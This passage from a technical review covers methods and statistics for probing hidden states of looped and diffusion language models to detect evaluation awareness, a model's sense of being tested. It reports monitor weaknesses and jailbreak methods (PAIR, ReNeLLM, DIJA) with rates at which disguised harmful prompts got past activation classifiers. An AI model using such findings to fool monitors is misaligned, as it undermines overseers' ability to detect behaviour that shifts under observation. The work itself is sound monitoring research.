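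Huginn improved up to about iteration 10 and then held steady. Blayney and colleagues have causal evidence that stability explains this kind of difference. They trained small versions of Parcae that differed in how strongly each iteration carried the old state forward. Predictions got worse past the depths used in training in models that carried the state forward at full strength, but not in models that let it decay.

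### Taking the readings

It is best to read the same layer at every iteration. The layer's weights are the same each time, and Olszowiec and colleagues found that attention heads in the loop's last layer largely keep their roles from one iteration to the next. Differences between the readings therefore come from the state. Comparing layer 10 at iteration 1 with layer 30 at iteration 3 would mix changes in the state with differences between the layers. In Ouro, a few middle layers are sensible candidates. Huginn has only four looped layers, so it is easy to try them all, with a separate probe for each.

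Wang and Reid point out that ordinary recording tools save one activation per layer and overwrite it on each pass, so they keep only the last iteration without warning. For Ouro-2.6B, a researcher should check that there are 192 saved activations per token and that those from different iterations are not identical.

**Averaging over random starts reduces noise in probe scores.** Huginn, Parcae and Rec-OLMo begin each run from noise, and early iterations still contain some of it. Suppose test prompts score 1 unit higher than deployment prompts on average, scores within each group vary with a standard deviation of 1, and the random start adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. A probe that reads a single run then has an AUROC of 0.69. Averaging each prompt's score over eight starts cuts the variance from the start to an eighth and raises the AUROC to 0.75. The averaged result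 is a better estimate of what the model represents, but a live monitor that saw each conversation once would achieve only 0.69. All eight runs of a prompt belong in the same fold because they are not independent examples. Ouro starts from the embeddings, so it needs no averaging.

**It is best to record the iteration count and keep it the same for all prompts.** If a model stops early on some tokens, the number of iterations can depend on the kind of prompt. When Geiping and colleagues let Huginn stop once its predictions had stopped changing, it ran about 3.5 iterations longer on questions about moral scenarios than on high-school maths. A probe that always reads the last iteration could use that difference alone to distinguish maths benchmarks from personal advice. Some of Huginn's states also drift steadily in one direction, and Geiping and colleagues suggest the model could use this to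 count iterations.

On prompt tokens, one long run produces the same states as every shorter run from the same random start. Huginn's state at iteration 8, for example, is identical whether the loop stops there or continues to 32, because later iterations don't affect earlier ones. This doesn't hold for tokens the model generates, since a different iteration count can change the words it has already written. A study should also record any memory-saving settings, because these may change the activations a probe reads even when they barely affect performance. Zhu and colleagues found that Ouro can reuse the stored attention data from its last iteration for all four iterations while generating text, with almost no loss in maths scores.

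**Runs beyond the trained depth need separate treatment.** For Ouro, this means anything past iteration 4. Readings from iterations 5 to 8 should not enter the search for the best site or an average over iterations, because the model partly malfunctions there. They are still useful for other questions, such as whether the probe's score keeps changing when the model's behaviour does. Huginn has no sharp limit because its training used random iteration counts, but very short runs are just as suspect as very long ones. With a single iteration, it solved none of the school maths problems that Geiping and colleagues gave it.

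### The best of 192 useless probes

Ouro-2.6B offers 48 × 4 = 192 read sites at each token position. Suppose a researcher trains a probe at every site and then scores them all on 100 new test prompts and 100 new deployment prompts. If a probe is useless, its AUROC varies around 0.5 with a standard error of

√((100 + 100 + 1) / (12 × 100 × 100)) ≈ 0.041

The highest of 192 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.73 standard errors above the mean, so the best of 192 useless probes would score about 0.5 + 2.73 × 0.041 ≈ 0.61. The table gives the same calculation for smaller searches, along with the score that the best probe in a useless set would beat only 5% of the time.

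| Search | Sites | Average best score | Beaten 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer at one iteration | 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| One layer at all four iterations | 4 | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| All layers at one iteration | 48 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| All layers at all iterations | 192 | 0.61 | 0.64 |

If a researcher tests probes at all 192 sites and applies the single-site threshold of 0.57 to each, about ten will appear to work even in a model with no signal. Choosing one layer beforehand and testing it at each of the four iterations avoids most of these false positives.

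In practice, sites are correlated, because neighbouring layers have much in common and, once a loop has settled, successive iterations of one layer are nearly identical. Two identical sites have identical AUROCs, so testing the second adds no chance of a high score by luck. In a simple model where four fifths of the variance in the scores is common to all 192 sites, the average best score falls from 0.61 with independent sites to about 0.55. The 5% threshold falls less, from 0.64 to about 0.61, because a chance choice of prompts can raise the scores at every site together. A correction that assumes independent sites will therefore usually be too strict, but one based on a guess at the overlap may be too lenient, since nobody knows the true overlap in advance.

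In held-out selection, the researcher picks the site on half of the prompts and reports its score on the other half. With 50 prompts of each kind in each half, the best of 192 independent useless probes would score about 0.66 on the half used for choosing and 0.50, on average, on the other. Testing on only half of the prompts raises the standard error to 0.058 and the threshold for the single chosen site from 0.57 to about 0.60. Nested cross-validation, which repeats the choice and the test on different splits, makes fuller use of a small data set.

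A permutation test keeps all the prompts and measures the luck directly. The researcher shuffles the test and deployment labels, swapping them within pairs if the prompts come in pairs, and repeats the whole procedure: training the probes, scoring every site and recording the best AUROC. After 1,000 shuffles,

p = (1 + number of shuffled bests at least as high as the real one) / 1,001

If the real best score is 0.63 and 40 of the 1,000 shuffled bests reach it, p is 41/1,001, or about 0.04. The shuffled runs use the same activations as the real one, so they contain the same overlap between sites. This test also shuffles the test labels, which the shuffled-label baseline leaves unchanged. A small p makes luck an unlikely explanation, but the probe could still be detecting prompt format.

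Lam-Muir (2026), in *Behaviour Is an Incomplete Measure of Reasoning Development*, took most of these precautions with a 30-million-parameter recurrent-depth model that answers questions about chains of relations. Lam-Muir fixed the token positions and folds before recording any activations and averaged the results over all four layers instead of keeping the best one. The probes had to pick the correct answer from 40 possibilities for questions that the model still got wrong. On questions in English-like sentences, they were right 5.6% of the time, compared with 2.5% for both chance and the same probes on an untrained model, and a test with 1,000 shuffles gave p = 0.013. But favouring the common answers would have scored 4.8%, so the probes' real advantage was less than one percentage point. The p-value doesn't show that the probes beat this simple guess, because the shuffled probes it compares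 them with averaged only 2.9%.

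## Testing whether a probe direction holds across iterations

A probe trained at iteration 4 of a looped model may not work at iteration 2 of the same layer. If it does, a monitor needs only one set of probe weights. Failure could mean that the model represents the property differently across iterations, or just that the probe is poor. Nobody has published this test for evaluation awareness, so the evidence comes from probes for answer quality in looped models and for harmful requests in standard transformers.

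A direction can hold across iterations in two senses. One is transfer, where the same weights still separate the two groups of prompts at another iteration. The other is alignment, where probes fitted separately at two iterations have a cosine similarity near 1. A probe can transfer well without close alignment, and poor alignment may only mean that one of the probes was fitted on too little data.

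### Building a transfer matrix

The researcher picks a layer and divides the prompts into a training set and a test set, keeping all iterations of a prompt in the same set. The researcher then trains a probe w_t at each iteration t and scores it on the test prompts at every iteration s:

A(t, s) = AUROC of the scores w_t · h(x, ℓ, s)

For a model with four iterations, training a probe at each iteration and testing it at all four gives 16 scores. A(t, s) is the score of the probe trained at iteration t and tested at iteration s. The useful comparison is between A(t, s) and A(s, s), the score of the probe trained at the iteration being tested. Each iteration also needs its own shuffled-label baseline.

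Neuroscientists use this method on brain recordings and call it temporal generalisation. According to *The representational dynamics of task and object processing in humans*, a classifier that works at two time points shows that the brain represents the information in a similar format at both, but failure at one of them shows a change of format only if the noise is stable. *Evidence for a deep, distributed and dynamic code for animacy* includes a matrix from a simulated deep network whose representation changed. Early classifiers worked only at neighbouring time steps, while late ones worked over a wider window but failed on early states.

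A matrix of AUROCs can overstate how well a probe transfers between iterations, for two reasons. Once the state in a loop like Huginn's has settled, transfer between late iterations is guaranteed, so only the entries where the state is still changing are informative. AUROC also doesn't change when all the scores shift by the same amount. *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence* (Varshney, 2026) simulated such a shift, and AUROC stayed at 0.804 while accuracy at the old threshold fell from 0.735 to 0.550. A new threshold recovered 91% of the lost accuracy, but only 17% to 37% when the simulation instead weakened the signal relative to the noise. A monitor that uses one threshold for all iterations therefore needs an accuracy matrix as well.

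### Kirin's matrix for Ouro

Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, ran this test on Ouro-RLTT, a version of Ouro-2.6B-Thinking with further reinforcement learning. The probes ranked finished candidate answers to the same question by quality. They compared two answers, A and B, by

s(A, B) = w · (h_A − h_B)

where h is the residual stream at one layer and iteration, averaged over the tokens. The questions came from five domains: maths, coding, logic, reasoning and alignment. Kirin's measure was how often the top-ranked candidate was among the best in its group, over 600 held-out groups. Chance was 0.28.

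At layer 8, probe accuracy was 0.40 at the first iteration, 0.56 at the second and 0.63 at the third. The third score was similar to those of probes on the last layers at iteration 4, which ranged from 0.61 to 0.64. Accuracy at layers 16 and 24 improved similarly. Ranking the answers by length did slightly worse than chance, so length doesn't explain the scores.

Kirin tested layer-8 probes at iterations other than the ones they were trained on. Each entry in the table is the change in accuracy relative to the probe trained at the iteration being tested.

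| Trained at | Tested at 1 | Tested at 2 | Tested at 3 | Tested at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iteration 1 | 0 | −0.102 | −0.234 | −0.211 |
| Iteration 2 | −0.017 | 0 | −0.023 | +0.007 |
| Iteration 3 | −0.067 | −0.010 | 0 | +0.008 |
| Iteration 4 | −0.045 | +0.002 | −0.015 | 0 |

Nearly all the large losses are in the top row. Probes from iteration 1 also lost 0.13 at iteration 4 on layer 16 and 0.11 on layer 24, while probes from iterations 2 and 3 had no measurable loss there. An earlier version of the paper, which applied probes only to later iterations, concluded that the first iteration stores the ranking in a different form.

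Kirin then tested probes from later iterations on earlier ones, and the results changed that conclusion. On iteration 1, the probe trained on iteration 4 did about as well as the probe trained on iteration 1. The differences were −0.021 on layer 16 and +0.009 on layer 24, neither distinguishable from zero. In the simulated network, by contrast, late classifiers failed on early states. Kirin now thinks that all four iterations largely share one direction, but that the first holds the information so weakly that a probe trained on it estimates the direction badly.

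The fitted weights seem to suggest that the probe direction changes across iterations. Between iterations 1 and 4, their cosine similarity was 0.27 on layer 8 and about 0.55 on the other two layers, compared with 0.82 to 0.96 between iterations 3 and 4. But Kirin points out that a badly estimated probe would have a low cosine similarity with a good one even if both were reading the same direction.

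### Why a low cosine doesn't prove rotation

Suppose the two groups of activations differ along a single true direction u of length 1, and their averages are a distance δ apart. Every entry of every activation also has independent noise with variance 1. With n examples per group, the difference of means is

ŵ = δu + e

where e is the estimation error. Each average has noise of variance 1/n per entry, so each entry of e has variance 2/n. Over d entries, the squared length of e is about 2d/n. In a high-dimensional space e is almost perpendicular to u, so

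cos(ŵ, u) ≈ δ / √(δ² + 2d/n)

Take d = 2,048, the width of Ouro-2.6B's residual stream, and n = 500. Then 2d/n is 8.19. Let the separation δ be 1 at an early iteration and 4 at a late one, with exactly the same u at both:

early: 1 / √(1 + 8.19) ≈ 0.33

late: 4 / √(16 + 8.19) ≈ 0.81

If the two errors are independent, they are nearly perpendicular. The cosine between the fitted directions is then about 0.27, the product of their cosines with the true direction, even though the true direction has not changed.

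The AUROC follows from the same quantities. A probe with cosine c to the true direction sees the groups δc apart. The difference between one test score and one deployment score then has mean δc and variance 2, so

AUROC = Φ(δc / √2)

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. This gives a small transfer matrix:

| Probe trained on | Tested on early state | Tested on late state |
|---|---|---|
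| Early state | 0.59 | 0.82 |
| Late state | 0.72 | 0.99 |

The late probe scores higher than the early probe on the early state because it estimates their shared direction more accurately. Even a perfect probe would score only 0.76 on that state. Raising the early probe's cosine similarity with the true direction from 0.33 to 0.9 would take about 17,500 examples per group.

Whether noise matters this much depends on the separation. Varshney measured separations between 33 and 61, in the same units, for harmful and harmless prompts in Qwen2.5-1.5B. With separations that large and 256 prompts per group, two independent estimates of the direction would have a cosine of at least 0.978, so a cosine of 0.27 would be strong evidence of a real change. Test and deployment prompts that match in format and topic are probably much harder to separate than harmful and harmless ones, but nobody has published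 their separation.

The researcher can measure the noise by splitting the training prompts into halves, A and B, and fitting a direction on each half at each iteration. A corrected cosine is

cos(early A, late B) / √[cos(early A, early B) × cos(late A, late B)]

With 500 examples per group in each half, the example gives 0.27 / √(0.11 × 0.66) ≈ 1, the correct value. The estimate is rough because the early halves agree so little, and it would typically be off by about a tenth.

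The numerator uses different halves because the same prompts can produce similar errors at both iterations. If the errors were identical, two true directions with these separations would have a fitted cosine of 0.55 even if they were perpendicular. Noise can therefore raise the fitted cosine as well as lower it.

### How well noise explains Kirin's results

If the direction is shared and its signal grows, a probe trained at the first iteration should do better when tested at a later one, as in the example, where its AUROC rises from 0.59 to 0.82. Kirin's iteration-1 probes did improve on layers 16 and 24, by about 0.06 and 0.08 in accuracy. On layer 8, the iteration-1 probe stayed at 0.40 when tested at iteration 4, while probes trained and tested at the same iteration gained 0.211 between iterations 1 and 4.

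The results of applying later probes to earlier iterations are also unconvincing on layer 8. At iteration 1, the iteration-4 probe scored only about 0.01 more than a probe trained on shuffled labels at iteration 1. Kirin acknowledges that the first iteration may store part of the ranking differently on this layer. The evidence for a shared direction therefore comes mainly from layers 16 and 24.

Even on those layers, the shuffled-label results are a problem for Kirin's reasoning that an unrelated direction would fall to chance, 0.12 to 0.15 below the transferred probes. The study's four shuffled-label probes scored between 0.33 and 0.42, well above chance, and Kirin has not found out why. None of the four was at iteration 1 on layer 16 or 24, where the comparison matters most. Kirin notes that the asymmetry could also come from changes in scale or in the shape of the noise, or from training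 the probes for only 60 steps.

The improvement over iterations also appeared in Ouro-2.6B, Ouro-2.6B-Thinking and Ouro-1.4B. At the earliest layer tested in each, iteration-1 probes lost 0.18 to 0.25 at iteration 4. Kirin did not try the backward moves on these models, so the evidence for a shared direction comes only from Ouro-RLTT. Probes trained on Ouro-RLTT also worked on the other two 2.6B models, with accuracy within 0.028 of those models' own probes.

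Huginn's accuracy rose from 0.33 to 0.44 over its first eight iterations. A probe trained on the first iteration showed no measurable loss at iterations 2 to 4, when accuracy had hardly improved, but a loss of 0.093 at iteration 8. Eight iterations cover only the start of Huginn's normal range.

These results all concern one property, and many of the wrong answers in the data were made by deliberately corrupting correct ones. In a small test on 16 questions, the same kind of probe scored at or below chance when used to identify which of the model's own answers were right. A direction can evidently hold across iterations and related models but fail on a slightly different task.

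Kirin's other main experiment shows how much a claim about hidden states depends on the baseline. A probe that read all four iterations over the first 48 tokens of reasoning predicted whether the final answer would be correct with an AUROC of 0.758, against 0.515 for token confidence. On a second set of questions, the probe scored 0.683, and a baseline that included question difficulty scored 0.681. Given two answers to the same question, the probe could still pick the correct one 74% of the time, but so could a simple classifier that read only the text.

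A transfer matrix for evaluation awareness needs the same controls for surface cues as a single score. A probe that detects lettered options might well have a very stable direction across iterations, because the options are in the prompt throughout. The training and test prompts should therefore come from the crossed set, and the matrix should show the input baselines beside every column.

### Reusing a probe after the model changes

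A probe can also transfer when the model itself changes, even if the probe direction has rotated. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes for harmful requests on four standard base models. He then applied them unchanged to two successors of each, the developer's chat model and a distilled model that DeepSeek had trained on reasoning written by its stronger R1 model. The prompts came from XSTest, where safe and unsafe requests use the same alarming words, as in killing a Python process and killing a person.

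Rotation here is the angle between the difference-of-means directions of the base model and its successor. If the two groups are spherically distributed with equal spread, a probe at an angle θ to the best direction keeps a fraction cos θ of the separation between them. At 30°, this is 87%, which would lower an AUROC of 0.92 only to about 0.89. The table compares this prediction with the results for the distilled models.

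| Base model | Rotation | cos θ | Share of separation kept | Change in AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 34.9° | 0.82 | 0.98 | −0.003 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.1° | 0.82 | 0.88 | −0.011 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 31.2° | 0.86 | 0.92 | +0.003 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 30.5° | 0.86 | 0.95 | +0.010 |

The share compares the old probe with a new one trained on the successor. The change in AUROC compares the old probe's scores on the two models, so it can be positive if the successor separates the groups better. For the chat models, the probe direction rotated by 17° to 34°, and the AUROC changed by −0.006 to +0.027. On prompts from another source, the AUROC changed by −0.015 to +0.053 across all eight successors.

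The probes may have kept more than cos θ because part of the rotation went into directions along which the prompts barely vary. The margins of error on these shares are wide, though, and Tsatsos treats the pattern as exploratory. Distillation also rotated most of the directions built from 38 unrelated labels, such as whether a prompt begins with "How", by amounts similar to the harmfulness direction, so the rotation was not specific to harmfulness.

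Cosines between probe directions from different models or iterations also depend on how the activations are scaled, because a few entries of the residual stream have very large values and can dominate the result. Without rescaling, the cosine for Qwen2.5-Math-7B ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 depending on which prompts Tsatsos left out. Dividing both models' activations by the base model's standard deviations made the cosine much steadier. The equivalent for a looped model is to divide the activations from every iteration by the standard deviations from one fixed iteration.

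*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) seems to contradict Tsatsos. Duan trained probes on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, then fine-tuned the models with small added weight matrices. Between 43% and 54% of the probes lost at least 0.05 in AUROC, depending on the method. Storing the weights at lower precision caused a loss that large in at most 3.3% of cases.

The two studies agree where they overlap. Duan's most stable probe was also built on XSTest and had a large loss in performance in only 8% of cases, compared with 57% for a probe that detects personal information. Retrained probes recovered most of the lost performance, so the signal was usually still in the model but had moved. How well a probe works after an update depends heavily on what it detects, and there is no comparable figure for evaluation awareness.

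### Turning a standard model into a looped one

A transfer matrix compares iterations within one model, so it can't show whether a probe built on a standard transformer would also work on a looped one. The cleanest test would be to take a standard model with a validated evaluation-awareness probe, convert the model to recurrent depth, and apply the original probe unchanged at every iteration. Three projects offer ways to do the conversion.

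*Retrofitting Recurrent Depth into a Pretrained Language Model* (Shapiro, 2026) splits the 24 layers of Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct into six opening layers, a repeated block of 12 and six closing layers. Before each iteration after the first, a small trained bridge mixes the output of the opening layers back into the state. With the added parts inactive, one iteration reproduces the original model exactly. One version freezes the original weights and trains only about 6 million added parameters, so it is the best starting point for this test.

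McLeish, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Pretrained Language Models to Think Deeper with Retrofitted Recurrence*, changed much more. To convert TinyLlama, they dropped six of its 22 layers, added a linear map at the entrance to the loop, started the loop from random noise and then continued training. If an old probe failed on the converted model, any of these changes could be the reason. They also converted OLMo-2 and Llama-3.2 models of about a billion parameters, and the converted models are public.

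*Dory1.0-4B* (2026) describes a larger conversion. The developers restarted an ordinary training run on the same data mixture, now running the middle 40 of the model's 72 layers as a loop. At each training step, about a tenth of the parallel copies of the model ran the loop only once, so the model was still trained on something close to its original computation. A researcher with checkpoints from before and after the change could test the same probe on both.

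This test still lacks a validated probe. Manek's probe for Qwen 2.5 0.5B reached only 0.711 on SAD, and Noël's shuffled directions showed that such scores can mean little. Donnelly and colleagues' model organism has a behavioural marker to check a probe against, but at 27 billion parameters it is much larger than any of these conversions. Someone would first have to use the crossed prompts to validate a probe on a smaller model.

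### What could break the old probe

The researcher should compare the old probe with a fresh one trained on the converted model, at the same layer and iteration.

| Old probe | Fresh probe | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | The old direction carried over |
| Fails | Works | The information is there, but in a different direction |
| Works | Fails | The fresh probe had too little data |
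| Fails | Fails | A linear probe can't read the information at this site |

A probe direction could fail to hold across iterations because of rescaling between iterations, the extra iterations themselves, or the training that followed the conversion. Separate checks can distinguish these causes.

**Rescaling.** Many models use a step that divides the state by its root-mean-square size r(h) and multiplies each entry by a learned factor g. If a probe that was trained on the unscaled state reads the rescaled one, its score becomes

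(w₁g₁h₁ + w₂g₂h₂ + … + w_d g_d h_d) / r(h)

Dividing each weight by its factor g removes the effect of g, but scores are still divided by r(h), which differs between prompts and can change their order. Two prompts with original scores of 6 and 5 and r(h) values of 3 and 2 would score 2 and 2.5 after normalization. It is therefore best to take all readings either before or after normalization, and to record which.

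Adding or removing rescaling inside a trained loop is much riskier. Ouro rescales its state after every iteration, while Huginn applies the corresponding step only once, before the output. In *Agreement rather than normalisation keeps depth reusable in looped language models*, Viakhirev, Borodin and colleagues (2026) removed the rescaling between iterations from Ouro-2.6B. On a task with two possible answers, accuracy after four iterations fell from 0.642 to zero because the model no longer gave either answer. A newly trained linear probe on the altered state scored 0.556, close to the 0.519 for shuffled labels, so the answer was no longer readable there.

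The size of the state stayed within about a factor of two of its value after one iteration, so monitoring its size would not have revealed the damage. Small models that Viakhirev and colleagues trained without the rescaling step from the start did at least as well as models trained with it. The model needs to run with the same loop it had in training. For a conversion, this means choosing the rescaling before training and keeping it unchanged afterwards.

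**Extra iterations.** A researcher can test the effect of looping before any training takes place. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Looped Transformers*, repeated middle layers of ordinary models without changing a single weight. Simply running the layers again usually made the model worse, because the later layers received states unlike those they had seen in training. Smaller steps worked better:

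xₖ₊₁ = (1 − 1/K) · xₖ + (1/K) · g(xₖ)

Here g is the block of repeated layers and K is the number of repeats. With K = 2, looping four layers of Qwen3-1.7B raised its average score on 16 tasks by 0.55 points, while looping all 28 layers lowered it by 27.7 points.

If the old probe fails on such a model, later training can't be the cause. Success is weaker evidence, because the small steps are meant to reach roughly the same end state as the original single pass. A converted model trained to do new work at each iteration may move much further from that state.

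A control can help separate the effect of adding a loop from that of the additional training. The control is the original model with the same additional training but no loop. Suppose the old probe scores 0.80 on the original model, 0.68 on the looped version and 0.70 on the control. Training then accounts for most of the drop, and looping for at most a small part. If the control instead stayed at 0.80, the loop would be the likely cause, either directly or through what the model learned to do with it. The matrix for the looped version could then show whether the old probe fails at every iteration or only after the first.

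## Choosing the denoising step in diffusion language models

A diffusion language model runs all its layers once per denoising step, much as a looped model runs its block once per iteration. Unlike a looped model, which passes its hidden state to the next iteration, a standard diffusion model discards its hidden states after each step and keeps only the partly finished draft. The evidence again comes from probes for properties other than evaluation awareness, mainly harmful requests, incorrect answers and how much of the draft is complete.

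### How a masked diffusion model writes

Most of this research uses LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B, two open masked diffusion models. They write an answer as follows:

1. The sampler (the program that runs the model) adds a fixed number of mask tokens after the prompt.
2. The model reads the whole sequence and predicts a token for every masked position.
3. The sampler keeps a few of these predictions, often the most confident ones, and discards the rest.
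4. The model reads the updated draft, and steps 2 and 3 repeat until no masks remain.

In training, the model sees texts with a random share s of their tokens masked and has to restore them:

loss = −(1/s) × Σⱼ log p(xⱼ | masked text)

The sum runs over the masked positions j. The model trains on partially masked text at every stage of completion, but its input does not include the current denoising step number.

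Suppose a sampler fills a 128-position answer in 64 steps, two positions per step. After step 16, 32 positions are visible and 96 (75%) are still masked. The model first reads all 32 visible tokens in step 17. Activations saved during step 16 reflect a draft with only 30, so it is easy to be off by one step. A position filled at step 16 goes through the model 16 times as a mask and 48 times as a visible token. The last two positions filled never go through as visible tokens, so collecting activations on the finished answer takes one extra run of the model.

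Many samplers divide the answer into blocks and finish one before starting the next. With blocks of 32, the tokens visible after step 16 are exactly the first quarter of the answer. Without blocks, those tokens could be anywhere in the answer, although *Lost in Diffusion* (2026) reports that LLaDA tends to fill answers nearly from left to right, while Dream's order is more flexible. Developers also train block-diffusion models, in which earlier text usually can't attend to later blocks, so the prompt's activations stay fixed while the answer fills in, as in a standard transformer.

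### Reading the prompt, the masks or the words

Attention in LLaDA and Dream runs in both directions, so each prompt token in the example has 64 activations per layer, one for each state of the draft. *Step-dLLM* (2026) points out that two-way attention also prevents exact reuse of stored attention data. Some faster samplers reuse old data anyway, as an approximation, so a study should record whether its sampler did.

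Adding masks after a prompt can be enough to make it harder for a linear probe to classify. Hazimeh, Abdelraheem and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Prompt*, trained one linear classifier on prompt tokens read alone and another on the same tokens read with 256 masks after them. On average across nine kinds of harmful prompt, 11.3% of prompts got past the first classifier and drew a harmful answer from LLaDA, compared with 17.6% for the second.

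The table compares the three kinds of position at step 17 of the example.

| Positions | Number | Reason to read them | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt tokens | All | They contain the evidence about the context | Their activations shift as the answer fills in |
| Still-masked positions | 96 | They may reflect what the model is about to write | Distant ones may contain little about the content |
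| Filled positions | 32 | They show how the model represents its own words | A classifier that reads the draft may do as well |

*Reasoning with Latent Tokens in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) notes that other positions can attend to the hidden states of masked positions, so these states could serve as intermediate reasoning. But some masked positions are more informative than others. *On the Role of Discreteness in Diffusion LLMs* (2025) describes an experiment that added 128 masks to each of 100 prompts and ran the model once. The model's predictions were fairly specific at the first few positions, but at distant ones it mostly predicted common tokens, punctuation or the end-of-text marker. Averaging over all 96 masked positions would probably dilute any signal, so the dozen or so nearest the prompt are a better choice.

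A standard diffusion model carries only the draft from one step to the next, so its activations at step 17 depend only on the prompt and the 32 visible tokens. A researcher can therefore save the drafts and recompute the activations later. The text baselines also have to include the draft, because a word count would detect a remark about benchmarks in it as easily as a probe would.

### The model's sense of its own progress

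An evaluation-awareness probe on a diffusion model could end up measuring how far along the answer is. Rulli, Fontanari and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Clocks*, trained small neural networks to estimate this from one hidden state at one position. Their measure of progress was

τ = 1 − (masked answer positions / all answer positions)

The experiments used LLaDA-1.5 and Dream, and varied the answer length and number of steps during training. The networks explained more than half of the variance in τ at every layer of LLaDA, and Dream gave similar results. Filled positions worked almost as well as masked ones. Linear probes also tracked progress in the early and middle layers, but in the last few they did no better than guessing the average.

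A linear probe on the last layers may still detect denoising progress if it averages over positions, even where a linear probe on a single token can't. When Rulli and colleagues averaged activations over many tokens and examples at each level of progress, the averages formed a smooth curve that lay mostly in one or two dimensions.

The models also use this information. Rulli and colleagues shifted late-layer activations towards the average for an earlier or later stage of denoising. Predictions became more confident when the shift was towards a later stage and less confident when it was towards an earlier one. Random shifts of the same size had no consistent effect. Steering Dream towards the end of the process cut its score on GSM8K maths problems from 68.8% to 23.1%, largely because it produced end-of-text markers too soon. LLaDA's score fell only from 84.3% to 81.0%.

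Rulli and colleagues consider this convenient because a probe doesn't need the step number as an input, but it creates a confound for evaluation awareness. Suppose the sampler gives benchmark questions 64 answer positions and user requests 256, and fills two per step. After 16 steps, the answers to benchmark questions are 50% filled and the answers to user requests are 12.5% filled. A probe that detects only progress would separate the two groups with an AUROC of 1. Samplers that accept every prediction above a confidence threshold cause the same problem, because easy answers finish in fewer steps.

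### Matching on the share still masked

To remove this confound, the researcher should give every prompt the same number of answer positions, block length and sampler settings, then read the activations at the same masked share instead of the same step number. If the shares don't match exactly, the researcher can sort the drafts into narrow bins by masked share and draw equal numbers of test and deployment prompts from each bin. The masked share alone should then distinguish the two groups no better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.5. A monitor that uses one threshold at several shares should also subtract the average activation at each share, giving both groups equal weight in the average.

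Matching drafts on the share of tokens still masked doesn't control for answer length. Suppose test prompts lead to 20-token answers and deployment prompts to 100-token answers, in a window of 128 tokens with blocks of 32. After step 16, both drafts are 75% masked, but the test answer is complete and followed by 12 end-of-text markers, while the deployment answer is 32% complete.

The difference in length can show up before the sampler has placed any words. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) describes a request to explain photosynthesis in two sentences. After one denoising step, the model predicted padding with near certainty at every position beyond 55, and the answer came to 50 tokens. In *Diffusion Language Models Are Natively Length-Aware*, Rossi, Cirò and colleagues (2026) used the model's representation of the prompt to trim the answer window before generation, with no significant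 loss of performance on four benchmarks. A probe on the first step could therefore separate multiple-choice questions from essay requests by expected length, even though every draft is fully masked.

The researcher can also match on final length, not counting padding. But if the model writes longer answers because it recognises a test, matching on length removes part of the effect the researcher wants to find.

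A fixed draft avoids that problem. The researcher places the same partly masked answer after each prompt in a test-deployment pair and runs the model once on each. The masks and visible words are identical, so any difference in the activations comes from the prompts. Leaving the end-of-text markers visible also fixes the answer's length. The model didn't write the draft, so the result may not hold for its own answers, but the task resembles its training, which consisted of completing other people's partly masked texts.

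### Harmful requests are readable before the first word

The best results for a safety probe on these models come from the first denoising step. Hazimeh and colleagues trained linear classifiers on final-layer activations from LLaDA-8B, LLaDA-1.5 and Dream, using 2,048 requests, half of them harmful. One classifier used the average activation over the prompt tokens, with no masks in the input, and the other used the average over 256 answer positions, all still masked. Both had an AUROC above 0.98 on held-out requests from the same sources. The requests were plainly worded, so a classifier based on word counts might also separate them well.

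The disguised requests are more informative. The table gives the percentage of prompts that got past each detector and got a harmful answer from LLaDA-8B. PAIR uses another model to rewrite the request repeatedly, ReNeLLM hides it inside a story, table or code, and DIJA mixes mask tokens into the prompt for LLaDA-8B to fill in.

| Prompts | No detector | Prompt classifier | Masked-answer classifier | Both combined |
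|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 13.9 | 1.1 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| PAIR | 100 | 1.7 | 30.0 | 0.6 |
| ReNeLLM | 100 | 23.3 | 39.4 | 14.4 |
| DIJA | 97.1 | 63.4 | 6.3 | 8.6 |

Neither read site is always better, which is a good reason to use both. At this stage, the masked positions contain only information from the prompt, so their advantage on DIJA comes from how they arrange it. Some of the advantage may also come from a format cue. The benign benchmarks contained ordinary prompts without masks, so these results can't show whether the classifier would flag a harmless fill-in-the-blanks request.

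The masked-answer classifier does more than predict whether LLaDA will refuse. Its median score was 0.998 for harmful requests that LLaDA complied with and 0.008 for harmless ones that it refused. However, it raised more false alarms than the prompt classifier. On harmless prompts with alarming wording, using the masked-answer classifier alone raised the refusal rate from 12.2% to 20%, while the prompt classifier added no refusals.

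Hazimeh and colleagues also trained probes at individual denoising steps and tested them at others, as in the transfer matrices for looped models. Some probes that worked well at one step did much worse at another. They also tried three training sets that mixed states from different steps. The best one for reading the first step combined the states before any words were filled in with those after each of the first 15 steps. The model filled in two tokens per step, so after 15 steps the draft had 30 of its 256 positions filled.

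Other evidence suggests that safety-related information appears in early steps. *Beyond Token Positions* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tracked the token predictions of LLaDA and Dream on harmful prompts. Signs of refusal were concentrated in the early steps and at the start of the answer, and the tokens the sampler fixed early strongly influenced whether the final answer was safe.

### Errors in the answer are easier to read later

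A probe for mistakes needs enough unmasked text to judge. *Rate-Resolved Text Evaluation with Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports a linear probe that reads LLaDA's masked positions to detect serious translation errors. Its AUROC was 0.659 with 10% of the tokens masked and 0.523, close to chance, with 90% masked.

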